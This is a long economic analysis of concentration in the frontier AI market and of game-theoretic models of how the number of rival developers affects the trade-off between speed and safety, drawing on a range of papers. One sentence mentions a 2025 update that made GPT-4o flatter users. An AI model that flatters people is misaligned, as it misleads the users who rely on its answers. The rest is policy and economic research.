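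The whole market was then worth about $3 billion, and those shares are long out of date. User numbers for 2026 suggest a closer contest. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September, and PPC Land reported in October that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. A monthly count includes people who open the app only once that month, so OpenAI's lead is probably larger than it looks.

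Another way to measure concentration is to count the firms that can build a leading model. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI. These firms' models have often been close substitutes. On a popular leaderboard in November 2024, where users compared two models' answers to the same request, the top model had a 55 percent chance of beating the second-ranked model and a 58 percent chance of beating the fourth-ranked one.

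The table turns these definitions into HHI values. The American line for high concentration is 1,800.

| Market | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre GPUs, early 2024 | 98% | at least 9,604 |
| All cloud infrastructure, third quarter of 2026 | 26% | about 1,360 |
| The same, if buyers consider only the top three | 43% | about 3,475 |
| Generative AI by seller, 2023 | 39% | at least 2,470 |
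| Generative AI by whose model it uses, 2023 | 69% | at least 4,810 |
| Four frontier developers, if they were equal | 25% | 2,500 |

Cloud computing falls below the concentration threshold when the market includes every seller in the world, but far above it for a buyer that needs more capacity than smaller sellers can offer. In *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets*, Reiko Aoki (2026), of Japan's competition authority, proposes a dashboard in place of a single index. Besides concentration, it would track entry, innovation, changes in rank, how easily customers switch and who can get the essential inputs.

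### Training costs and natural monopoly

A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply it more cheaply than two or more could. AI models seem to fit this definition because training one costs a great deal, while answering one more question costs very little. If a model costs $1 billion to train and the market's questions cost $5 billion to answer, one firm can serve the market for $6 billion, while four firms with their own models would spend $9 billion. If the four sell identical models and fight a price war, none will recover its $1 billion. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have argued on similar grounds that AI needs the kind of regulation governments apply to railways and electricity.

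Normally, growth eases the problem. Take N equal firms that compete as Cournot assumed, with customers who spend a fixed total of S. Each firm sells S/N and keeps a margin of 1/N, so it earns S/N² before paying its fixed cost, F. New firms enter until that profit just covers the cost, which gives

N = √(S/F).

If F is $1 billion, a $16 billion market can support four firms and a $1,600 billion market can support forty.

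Sutton showed in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) why an industry may stay concentrated as its market grows if its fixed costs are endogenous sunk costs, meaning unrecoverable spending whose size the firms choose. Firms spend on research or advertising to make their products more attractive than their rivals', and a bigger market makes it worthwhile to spend more.

Let β be the percentage by which a firm must raise its outlay to improve quality by 1 percent. In Sutton's model, a firm that moves 1 percent ahead of its equal rivals gains 1 percent of 2S(N − 1)²/N³, and pays an extra 1 percent of βF. Firms keep raising their spending until the two are equal. Since entry also makes F equal to S/N², the size of the market cancels out:

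2(N − 1)²/N = β.

If β is 4.5, N is 4. If the market grows from $16 billion to $1.6 trillion, each firm's spending rises from $1 billion to $100 billion, but there are still four firms. Sutton tested the theory on food and drink industries in six countries. Larger countries tended to have less concentrated markets for products that firms barely advertised, such as sugar, but not for heavily advertised ones.

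Frontier AI has followed a similar course so far. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that developers' spending on computing power for frontier training runs roughly tripled every year for 15 years. In March 2026 OpenAI alone had annualized revenue of more than $25 billion, over eight times the size of the entire market in 2023, yet there were still about four firms at the frontier. This is weak support for Sutton's explanation, because a shortage of chips or skilled researchers could also have kept the number of firms that low.

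His model also supports the other side of the argument, because when extra quality is very expensive, outspending rivals achieves little and more of them survive. If doubling quality takes ten times the spending, β is about 3.3 and there is room for three firms; if it takes a thousand times the spending, β is about 10 and there is room for six. The scaling laws that relate computing power to test performance suggest the higher β. But they don't measure what customers will pay for better performance, and if a slightly better model wins most of the business, the lower β may be more accurate.

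Korinek and Vipra conclude that rising costs are quickly reducing the number of firms that a market of any given size can support. They add that the market is also growing, and leave open whether costs or the market will grow faster. In an earlier draft of the same work, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2024), they expected a two-tier market, with a few well-funded developers holding some market power at the frontier and intense competition among everyone behind them.

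### Feedback from users and from the models themselves

Social networks came to dominate partly because each new member made the service more useful to the others. Chatbots lack this direct effect, but they could benefit indirectly from new users, whose questions and ratings become training data that improves the model and attracts more people. Whether this lets a leader pull away depends on how quickly the benefit of extra data declines. If it declines fast, a small developer learns more from its next million users than a large one does, and the economist Joshua Gans has shown that the follower can then gain ground. Korinek and Vipra do not consider user data the main source of improvement, and they worry more about habit keeping people with the product they already know.

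A developer can use its best model to write code and run experiments for the next one, so the firm with the best model may also make the fastest progress, a feedback loop that social networks never had. Google said in late 2024 that AI was producing more than a quarter of its new code, and by late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading developers.

Suppose the leading developer is six months ahead and its tools let it work 20 percent faster than its nearest rival. In a year it does work that would take the rival 14.4 months, so its lead grows to 8.4 months. The lead would stop growing if each further advance became hard enough to offset the extra speed, or if the rival could copy the leader's results. Because the leader can benefit from a model without selling it, a comparison of released models could show a steady gap while the gap between the developers' internal models widened.

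### Goldstein and Salib's reply

Philosopher Simon Goldstein and law professor Peter Salib, who both have ties to the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, think the model market is competitive and will stay so. As evidence, they note that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have each had a plausible claim to the best model within two or three years. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (the word fragments a model reads) for o3, but only $1.25 for GPT-5, the better model that replaced it in 2025.

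Goldstein and Salib then dispute that the fixed costs are large relative to the size of the market. They compare about $1 billion to train GPT-5 with perhaps $5 billion to run OpenAI's models for its users and more than $13 billion in yearly revenue. This shows that duplicating the training wastes little, which is more useful for policy than whether AI meets the definition of a natural monopoly. The comparison doesn't quite rule out a natural monopoly, because under the definition they use, any fixed cost with a constant cost per answer makes one firm cheaper than two. The $1 billion also leaves out most of what a company must spend to stay at the frontier. Goldstein and Salib attribute frontier companies' losses largely to spending on research and growth. A rival that wants to keep up must pay for research too, so much of that spending belongs with the fixed costs.

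Their central argument concerns fast followers, developers that match the frontier some months later. OpenAI spent over $100 million to train GPT-4, the best model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a clearly better model, V3, for just over $5 million. Critics objected that the $5 million excludes the research behind the model. The reply is that OpenAI's figure excludes research too, and that others can now build on what DeepSeek found.

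Developers can follow the leader cheaply for two reasons. Better methods halve the cost of reaching a given level of performance about every eight months, so a model that cost $100 million would cost $12.5 million to match two years later. And because performance rises slowly with computing power, a follower can spend far less than the leader and end up only slightly behind. Goldstein and Salib estimate that followers trail by about six months. A developer that spends heavily to lead can therefore charge a premium only for tasks that no free model can yet do. They suggest that railways, too, would have had little monopoly power if the cost of laying track had halved every eight months.

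Goldstein and Salib argue that user data has become less important since late 2024, when developers turned to reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and training strengthens whatever reasoning led to correct answers. Engineers who can design good problems and realistic practice environments become the scarce resource. Giving too much weight to users' approval can do harm, as OpenAI found in 2025 when an update made GPT-4o flatter people. Goldstein and Salib admit that user data could regain its value for jobs that a model must learn in the physical world, such as an electrician's. They also expect differences in style and skill to keep several products on the market, because some customers prefer Claude for code and ChatGPT for mathematics, and may pay for both.

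They recommend that governments leave the market alone for now. They think some market power is useful because the prospect of a temporary premium encourages innovation, and followers keep that premium temporary. In a footnote, they set aside the possibility that slower progress would be safer, calling it a separate question from market power. They also don't discuss the research feedback loop, which is the strongest reason to think that followers could fall behind.

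### What the evidence from late 2026 supports

At the end of 2026, the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, came from Chinese developers and were still within months of the best closed models. Sebastian Raschka reported that December in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the leading open-weight model on December 3 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot. If the research feedback loop had been as powerful as Korinek and Vipra feared it might become, the gap should have grown much larger over two years. The leading developers do have stronger unreleased models, so the gap in what they can use for research is larger than the gap in what they sell.

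The supply of freely available models that trail the frontier is also not guaranteed. In November, Alibaba, whose Qwen models Goldstein and Salib count among them, did not release the weights of its new flagship, Bloomberg reported. The same month, an American rule began to require licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply substantial computing power to Chinese companies. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to that computing power entirely, according to unnamed sources in *The Business Times*. Competition among models thus depends partly on who can buy chips, the most concentrated of the three layers.

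Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on December 4 in *Measuring Model Capabilities for Pacing the Frontier* that better algorithms have contributed more than larger training runs to recent gains in capability. He also wrote that Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates have typically been too high. Outsiders cannot easily check these claims, which come from a company describing its own models. Estimates for other companies have been unstable too. The first version of Korinek and Vipra's paper gives a cost of $630 million for Google's Gemini, about three-quarters of it for computing. The second version, seven months later, gives $130 million for the computing used to train Gemini Ultra.

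If a frontier model takes less computing power than outsiders supposed, the final training run is a lower barrier than Korinek and Vipra assumed. Faster algorithmic progress should also help followers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) gave an earlier outside estimate of about sixfold algorithmic progress a year, which would halve costs in under five months instead of eight.

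But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Developers find better algorithms by running many experiments, and they publish their methods less freely than they did before ChatGPT. The spending that keeps a firm at the frontier may therefore have moved from one huge training run to thousands of smaller ones. Firms cannot recover this money either, and rivals can escalate the spending in the same way, so Sutton's argument still applies. A follower avoids much of the cost by waiting to see what works for the leader.

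On balance, the evidence fits the two-tier market described in Korinek and Vipra's earlier draft, in which few firms can lead but many can cheaply offer the performance the leaders had a few months earlier. The leaders' market power depends on how much customers will pay to be those few months ahead, and OpenAI's revenue suggests that many will pay a good deal. The short lead also limits how long a leader can hold back a finished model for testing before free models catch up.

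### Entry, exit and a possible crash

A market with four leaders could still be contestable if newcomers could easily enter and leave. Korinek and Vipra call frontier AI contestable because xAI had a model in the top three within 17 months of its founding, though they add that entry requires someone willing to spend the necessary amounts. OpenAI and Anthropic themselves overtook Google, which seemed to have every advantage in 2017. Goldstein and Salib also cite an article on competition in AI by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body whose members include Google, Amazon and Meta. All three companies would prefer regulators to see the market as competitive.

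These examples show that entry is possible for people with billions of dollars, but the record is mixed on whether they can recover their money when they leave. A developer can rent out its data centres, and the 3 percent of the cloud market that SpaceX and xAI now hold suggests there is demand for them. But a model that free rivals will match in months has little resale value. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI in exchange for a $650 million licensing deal, and Amazon and Google made similar arrangements with Adept and Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of competing contributed a lot to these exits. The threat of entry probably limits what the leaders can charge, but far less than the theory of contestable markets would require.

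Investors are betting that the leaders will earn high profits anyway. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes four possible futures, which differ in how interchangeable models become and how much capital it takes to build one. Suppliers of chips and computing power do well in all four, but the valuations of frontier developers make sense only in the one where models remain distinct and very expensive to build.

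America's railways are the usual precedent for what might follow. They had three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896, according to Fortune (2026), and at the peak in the early 1870s construction accounted for nearly 5 percent of national output. Bankers reorganised the bankrupt lines, and by the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the country's track, as Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* recounts. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that dominant AI firms could absorb their rivals in the same way unless regulators act first.

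A crash would hit some developers harder than others, because Google can pay for its models out of other profits, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend far more on outside investors. If one of four equally sized developers bought another, the HHI would rise from 2,500 to 3,750. Synergy's chief analyst already expects consolidation among the newer cloud companies, because many will struggle to make a profit. West cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that even the big technology companies will generate enough cash to cover only half of the nearly $3 trillion they will spend through 2028.

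A failed AI developer would leave its buyer with less of lasting value than a bankrupt railway did. The railway's buyer acquired track that lasted for decades and was expensive to duplicate, while the AI developer's buyer would get ageing chips, a model that would soon be ordinary, and staff who are free to leave. A crash would probably leave fewer developers at the frontier, but it could also make following them cheaper, because chips from failed companies would sell at a discount and open-weight models would remain available even if their developers failed.

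## How the number of rivals changes the choice between speed and safety

Free models that trail the frontier by a few months make it expensive for a leader to keep testing a finished product. Economists and philosophers who have formally modelled the choice between speed and safety disagree about whether more rivals mean less testing. Of four models published between 2013 and 2026, one implies that extra rivals usually add risk, and another that two rivals can be more dangerous than ten. In a third, risk rises when the same resources are split among more firms. The fourth has only two firms, which may release their products too early or too late.

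Each model uses game theory. It defines the players, their choices and their payoffs, and its solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player would gain by changing only its own. These models can't establish how dangerous AI is, but they can show which assumptions a conclusion depends on, and here changing one assumption reverses the conclusion.

### When only the winner's precautions matter

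*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losers took.

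A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ measures how widely teams differ in skill. Cutting corners rarely changes the winner when µ is large, but even a small reduction in safety can do so when µ is small.

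Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All of them choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount h, its chance of winning rises by h/µ. Winning in a rival's place is worth se to it, so it gains hse/µ. The cost is that its own AI becomes more dangerous by h, which matters only in the cases where it would have won anyway, and those have probability 1/n. The gain and the cost balance at

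s = µ/(en).

The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero once µ reaches en. With µ = 1 and e = 1, it is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. If enmity (e) falls to 0.5 and µ stays at 1, two teams take every precaution, while five run a 60 percent risk of disaster.

Extra teams increase the danger here by reducing how much each team expects to lose from being reckless. At any given level of safety, a team gains the same amount from cutting corners whether it has one rival or four. But with four rivals, its own precautions affect the outcome only one time in five, so it has less reason to take them.

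More information makes this race more dangerous. If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader needs to worry only about the runner-up, which is behind by some gap Δ. If the leader's safety level is s, the runner-up can overtake only by lowering its own to s − Δ. Its expected payoff would then be s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it let the leader win, so it stays back as long as s is no more than Δ/e. The leader can therefore choose a safety level as high as Δ/e without being overtaken. Adding teams narrows the gap between the top two, which lowers that level. With µ and e both at 1, the risk is 67 percent for two teams and 83 percent for five.

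Armstrong and colleagues find that adding teams generally raises the risk, but it can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, weak teams take the big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. With enmity at 0.5 and µ = 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56 to 72 percent. At µ = 6, where skill matters far more than recklessness, the same change lowers an already small risk from 2.1 to 0.5 percent.

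### When the least careful player sets the risk

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, starts from a different kind of disaster, one that would be equally bad whichever side caused it. Some physicists on the Manhattan Project feared that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, is supposed to have accepted a probability of no more than about three in a million. Polborn calls such precision fantasy, because the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had the right model. In an early hydrogen bomb test, the explosion was two and a half times as large as the designers had calculated.

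In Polborn's game, each of N players chooses x, how loosely to restrict its technology. A catastrophe occurs if the highest x exceeds a threshold that nobody knows. In a catastrophe, every player loses 1. Otherwise, one player wins a prize worth π and the others get nothing, so π is the value of the prize relative to the loss from catastrophe.

Looser restrictions make a technology stronger. If xᵢ is the strength of player i's technology, player i wins with probability xᵢ^α divided by the sum of x^α over all players, where α measures how decisive a technical lead is. If one of two players is 10 percent stronger, it wins 52 percent of the time when α = 1 and 95 percent of the time when α = 30.

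In any equilibrium where no player randomizes, all players are equally reckless. A player more cautious than its most reckless rival could match that rival and improve its chance of winning without adding any danger. How reckless they all become depends on the player with the highest π, because it is most tempted to go further. It is always an equilibrium for all players to drop all restraint, but Polborn focuses on the safest equilibrium, which the players have a common interest in reaching.

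For any shared level short of total recklessness to hold, the most eager player must not want to go slightly beyond it. That requires

απ(N − 1)/[N(N + π)] ≤ ε.

The left side is the pull towards recklessness. On the right, ε is the survival elasticity, the percentage by which the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls when x rises by 1 percent. If raising x from 100 to 101 lowers that chance from 60 to 58.8 percent, a fall of 2 percent, then ε is 2. In the simple case where danger rises in proportion to x, a pull of G leads to catastrophe with probability G/(1 + G), unless the players reach the maximum x first.

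With α = 1 and π = 0.1, going from two players to four lowers the pull from 0.1/(2 × 2.1) = 0.024 to 0.3/(4 × 4.1) = 0.018, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 2.3 to 1.8 percent. With π = 10, the same change raises the pull from 0.42 to 0.54 and the probability from 29 to 35 percent.

An extra rival makes a small improvement in strength less likely to decide the contest, which weakens the temptation to take risks. But it also shrinks each player's expected share of the prize, so a player has less to lose from a catastrophe. This second effect hardly matters when π is small, because nearly all of the loss is then the catastrophe itself, and "dead is dead", as Polborn puts it, however many others die. It matters more as π grows, because the player's share of the prize becomes most of what it can lose.

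Polborn proves that two is the worst number of rivals whenever π is 1 or less. A player with π = 1 would be indifferent between the status quo and a coin toss between victory and catastrophe. A player with π = 10 would accept a 91 percent chance of catastrophe for a 9 percent chance of winning. Polborn thinks almost nobody would take even the coin toss, which is convincing if the catastrophe is human extinction.

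It is less convincing for a company facing a smaller disaster. Polborn counts events like the sudden loss of most traditional jobs as catastrophes, and a company's shareholders can lose no more than their investment, however much others lose. Their π could therefore be well above 1. For values between 5 and 11, the formula makes four rivals the worst number, and there are about four frontier developers.

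As a firm's loss from a catastrophe shrinks to only the profits it hoped to earn, the pull approaches α(N − 1)/N. This rises with each added rival, from 0.5 with two firms to 0.75 with four when α is 1. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) makes this assumption about losses in a model where two firms decide when to stop developing and a disaster reduces all later profits to zero. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both eventually stop. The technology goes at least as far as a monopolist would take it, but no further than a firm would go if it wrongly expected its rival to stand still. The paper's argument for the upper limit extends to more than two firms.

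Polborn's result about the number of rivals also assumes that the most eager player stays the same, but a real entrant may be more eager than the existing rivals. If a third rival with π = 0.3 joins two with π = 0.1, the pull rises from 0.024 to 0.061, even though a third rival as cautious as the first two would have lowered it. By Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, the extra danger is not structural, because replacing the entrant with a more cautious one would remove it.

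### Whose carelessness counts

The two models differ in many ways, but one assumption accounts for most of their disagreement about numbers. Keep Polborn's players, prize and contest, and borrow from Armstrong and colleagues the rule that only the winner's precautions matter. A player's looseness now does harm only if that player wins, which happens with probability 1/N. Polborn doesn't work out this variant, but the same steps give a pull of

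απ(N − 1)/[N(1 + π)],

which rises with N whatever the value of π. The table shows the pull under both rules, with α = 1.

| Rivals | Least careful sets the risk, π = 0.1 | Least careful sets the risk, π = 10 | Only the winner counts, π = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.024 | 0.42 | 0.045 |
| 3 | 0.022 | 0.51 | 0.061 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.54 | 0.068 |
| 10 | 0.009 | 0.45 | 0.082 |

Which rule is more realistic depends on the harm. If the first superhuman system could prevent all others from existing, only its builder's care would matter. If the danger is a model that helps amateurs make a biological weapon, a careless developer in fifth place can do as much damage as the leader. Many developers follow the frontier at low cost, which makes the second rule more realistic for harms that today's models could cause. Having so many developers also makes it more likely that at least one is much less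 careful than the rest.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum essay about races between two sides, assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. Its author notes in a comment on the essay that the game changes if a loser's unsafe AI can also cause one. Over a range of high risks, each side then does best to hold back regardless of what the other does, because joining the race adds to the danger.

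In Polborn's model, every player faces the same unknown threshold. If one technology is safe at a given x, so are all the others, and a second player at that level adds no risk. If each technology had its own threshold and the players behaved as before, two players who each run a 2.3 percent risk would together have a 4.5 percent chance of causing at least one catastrophe. Four players at 1.8 percent each would have a 7 percent chance. Each of the four is more careful, but the total danger is higher because more players could cause a catastrophe. The players would presumably behave differently in this version, so the figures only indicate how much the shared threshold could matter.

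### Dividing a fixed budget

A year after the first model, Polborn and two colleagues at the University of Chicago reached a less reassuring conclusion about adding firms. Their paper, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), models firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which delays AGI but reduces the risk that it will be catastrophic. Being first is enormously valuable, but a catastrophe hurts everyone, including firms that lost the race or never joined it.

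If the industry has a fixed pool of resources, dividing it among more firms shifts more of the pool from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Suppose an industry has 1,000 engineers. A single firm might assign 500 of them to safety, since it has no rivals. Ten firms with 100 engineers each could start with the same division, but each would be tempted to move 20 people from safety to speed. Once all ten have done so, none has gained on the others, and the industry has 200 fewer people working on safety.

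In Polborn's earlier model, restricting an AI makes it weaker in the contest but uses no money or staff, so splitting up an industry cannot reduce the resources available for safety. The two papers are therefore less contradictory than their conclusions suggest. This model covers rules that a developer could impose at no direct cost, such as refusing to let an AI act without permission, while the other paper covers work that someone has to do, such as testing.

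In the later model, each firm can expect to benefit overall from the arrival of AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, each firm expects to lose overall, yet they all keep racing. Dziuda, one of the model's three authors, says they do so "because other firms are racing" (UChicago Harris, 2026). A firm that dropped out would still suffer if a rival's AGI caused a catastrophe.

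An example with invented numbers shows how joining the race can be rational. Suppose a firm values winning at 50 and a catastrophe at −100. Four rivals are already racing, with an 18 percent risk of catastrophe, so the firm's expected payoff from staying out is −18. If it joins, the risk rises to 20 percent, for an expected loss of 20, but the firm has a one-in-five chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. That chance is worth 0.8 × 0.2 × 50 = 8, which brings its expected payoff to −12. The firm therefore joins, although it would prefer that nobody built AGI. UChicago Harris offers this as an explanation for why executives warn publicly about advanced AI while spending billions to develop it. Other explanations also fit this behaviour. For example, the executives may expect to be more careful than whoever would replace them.

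In this model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on risk depends on the number of firms. Extra resources can make AGI safer when the industry is below the critical size, because firms spend some of them on safety, but make it more dangerous when the industry is above that size. A government that restricted computing power could therefore reduce risk in a market with many developers and increase it in a market with few. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

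A fixed pool of resources describes a merger fairly well, since the same engineers and chips end up under fewer managers. It describes entry less well. When xAI joined the frontier, it brought billions of dollars that had not previously funded AI research, so the number of firms and the total resources both rose. The effect of entry also depends on the newcomer's priorities. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project can sometimes improve welfare, even though it adds a competitor, because private firms may respond by slowing down.

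### When firms wait too long

The other three models assume that competition pushes firms to go faster or take more risks. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, allow for the opposite effect. They ask whether two competing firms release their products earlier than they would if they chose the dates together to maximize their combined profit. This comparison isolates the effect of rivalry, but it can't show how adding a third firm would change the result.

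The model has two periods, and a firm can either release its AI immediately or test it during the first period and then decide whether to release it. The AI is unsafe with probability λ. A safe product earns 1 per period for a firm that has the market to itself. An unsafe product costs its maker L on release and costs society more than L. Firms that release at the same time split the market and any liability equally. Release reveals whether a product is safe, and the firm withdraws an unsafe one after the first period. Testing catches an unsafe product with some probability and never flags a safe one as unsafe.

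The first-mover advantage comes in the second period. A firm that already has a safe product on the market when its rival arrives keeps a share k, which is more than half. The authors attribute this to feedback from users and models, and to the trouble of switching once an AI assistant has learned a customer's habits.

The firms' risks may also be correlated. Developers use similar methods, so if one firm's AI is safe, the other's is more likely to be safe too. In this model, the correlation can speed up release, although one might expect a shared weakness to make everyone more cautious.

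To see why, assume that tests are perfect and that λ = 0.55 and L = 1. Immediate release has an expected value of 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10 in the first period, and it teaches a firm nothing that testing would not. Two coordinated firms would both test first. A competing firm must also consider what it gains by arriving before its rival. That gain is the probability that both products are safe, multiplied by k − ½, since a head start is only worth having if the rival turns up later with a product that works. (Both periods count equally here.)

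With k = 0.9 and independent risks, both products are safe with probability 0.45² = 0.2025. The gain from early release is then 0.081, which is less than the loss of 0.10 if the rival waits. If the rival also releases at once, the two firms share the market and each loses only 0.05, so early release is worthwhile. Both waiting and both rushing are therefore equilibria, and fear of missing out can lead both firms to rush, which is the worse outcome. If the risks are perfectly correlated, both products are safe with probability 0.45 and the gain is 0.18. Each firm then releases immediately whatever the other does, in a race to the bottom. With a weaker first-mover advantage of k = 0.6, the gain is at most 0.045 and both firms wait, however similar their technologies are.

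Imperfect tests can produce the opposite problem. If the risks are perfectly correlated, each firm can learn from the other's release whether its own product is safe, so each would like the other to release first. The table gives a firm's expected profit over both periods when λ = 0.59, k = 0.6, L = 1 and tests catch 80 percent of unsafe products.

| | Rival releases now | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
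| Firm releases now | 0.115 | 0.066 |
| Firm waits | 0.164 | 0.099 |

Each firm earns more by waiting, whatever its rival does, so neither releases and each earns 0.099. If both had released at once, each would have earned 0.115. Choi and colleagues call this outcome insufficient entry.

The word "insufficient" refers to the firms' combined profit. An early release is partly an experiment on the public, and if the product is unsafe, people outside the firms bear much of the harm. When that harm is large, the paper finds that society usually does best if neither firm releases in the first period, so a delay that lowers the firms' profit may be what everyone else would want.

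Choi and colleagues identify three regimes, depending on λ, the chance that a product is unsafe. They assume that immediate release loses money on average, set L to 1 and give both periods equal weight. With k = 0.8, a race to the bottom can occur when λ is between 50 and about 62 percent. Between 62 and 73 percent, the typical problem is too little entry. Above 73 percent, firms don't release early whether they compete or coordinate, so competition causes no distortion. Both problems appear only for some combinations of testing accuracy and correlation.

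These percentages look high because setting L = 1 limits a firm's loss from a disaster to one period's monopoly profit. If a disaster cost nine times that much, immediate release would lose money on average at a λ of just over 10 percent. More accurate testing isn't a reliable fix either. In most of the cases the authors examine, it can make both distortions more or less likely, because it changes what the firms would do together as well as what each does alone.

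In the single-firm version of the model, some level of liability makes the firm choose the release date that is best for society. Two competing firms under the same liability rule may still release too early. Among the four models, this is the clearest case of competition causing haste that a monopolist with the same technology and legal risk would avoid.

### Market structure or technology

The number of firms explains less in these models than the argument about numbers suggests. In Polborn's numerical example with π = 0.1, going from two rivals to four lowers the chance of catastrophe from 2.3 to 1.8 percent. Raising α from 1 to 30 increases that chance to 42 percent for two rivals and 35 percent for four. Skill has a similarly large effect in the 2013 model. When no team knows any team's capability and enmity is at its maximum, doubling µ from 1 to 2 lowers the risk from 50 percent to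 zero for two teams, and from 80 to 60 percent for five. Armstrong and colleagues suggested directing research towards approaches where recklessness brings little advantage, which would help regardless of the number of teams.

In Polborn's model, a sole developer has no incentive to trade safety for speed, because it gets the prize whatever it does. This exaggerates how careful a monopolist would be, since a real one could charge more for a more capable model. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the monopolist keeps developing until the extra profit no longer justifies the extra danger. Both models therefore imply that a monopoly is at least as safe as a duopoly, but they differ on whether a monopoly is safe.

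Technology and market structure are also hard to separate. The correlation between rivals' risks depends mostly on technology, but it would rise if concentration led every firm to build on the same few systems. The first-mover advantage depends on how easily customers can leave, and Bain would have counted customers' attachment to existing products as part of market structure. A rule that let customers take their data and settings to another provider could reduce k without changing the technology or the number of firms.

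The value of α depends on what developers think they are competing for. Several AI companies with similar models now sell to hundreds of millions of people, which suggests that a small lead wins only a little extra business. But a developer that expects the first AGI to give its owner permanent control of the market would act as if α were very large. Developers in the same market could therefore behave differently if they disagree about the prize.

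Nobody has tested any of the four models against data on AI developers' behavior. A test would require safety budgets, testing times and release dates from before and after a rival entered or left the market. The values of α, π, µ, k and λ in the examples are illustrative and aren't based on measurements of frontier developers. Even the sign of Polborn's result for a third rival depends on whether π is above or below 1, and nobody has estimated π for a real company.

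The models make predictions that evidence could contradict. In Polborn's basic model, the only stable outcome is for rivals to be equally reckless, so lasting differences in how tightly developers restrict their AI systems would count against it. Some differences would fit an extension in which a more dangerous technology also costs more to develop, because less eager players may then hold back. Choi and colleagues' reasoning implies that a serious failure at one developer should delay releases at others with similar technology, provided that those other developers' own tests are weak. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect each firm to devote a smaller share of its resources to safety as more firms enter. Researchers could begin by measuring the share of staff who work on safety, though companies differ in which jobs they count as safety work.

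## Whether profits and customers reward safety: evidence from other industries

Models of racing developers reach different conclusions partly because they rest on different assumptions about what a firm loses when its product does harm. Economists have studied such losses directly in several older industries. They counted plane crashes, hospital deaths, reactor malfunctions and faked exhaust tests, and compared firms that differed in profits or number of rivals.

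### What a safer product is worth to its seller

*Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (Spence, 1975) explains why a monopolist may choose the wrong level of quality. A monopolist that charges everybody the same price can raise it only as far as the marginal buyer, who is only just willing to buy, will accept. It therefore improves its product only if that buyer would pay for the improvement. Other customers may value the improvement far more or far less, but the price does not reflect this.

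Let P(x, q) be the price at which a firm can sell x units of quality q, and c(q) the cost of making each unit. For a given x, the monopolist improves its product until

∂P(x, q)/∂q = c′(q).

The left side is what slightly better quality is worth to the marginal buyer. The best level for the buyers and the seller together is the one at which the average buyer's valuation equals the extra cost:

(1/x) ∫₀ˣ [∂P(v, q)/∂q] dv = c′(q).

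Suppose better testing costs $5 per customer. If the marginal buyer would pay $2 more for it and the average buyer $10 more, the monopolist skips the testing, although the average buyer values it at twice its cost. If the marginal buyer would pay $8 more and the average buyer $3 more, the monopolist tests more than its customers as a whole would want. The second case could apply to AI if the business customers still hesitating to buy are the ones most worried about errors.

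A firm with rivals can lose any customer, even an eager one, so competition tends to give buyers what they want in the things they can judge for themselves. Suppose skipping tests saves a seller $5 per customer but exposes each customer to $10 of expected harm. Customers who know this will stay only if the price falls by $10, so the seller loses money by skipping the tests. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025), whose author works for a company that insures AI products, reviews the theory. In the simplest models, the number of sellers has little effect on how product safety responds to the law, because informed customers will also pay a monopolist less for a riskier product.

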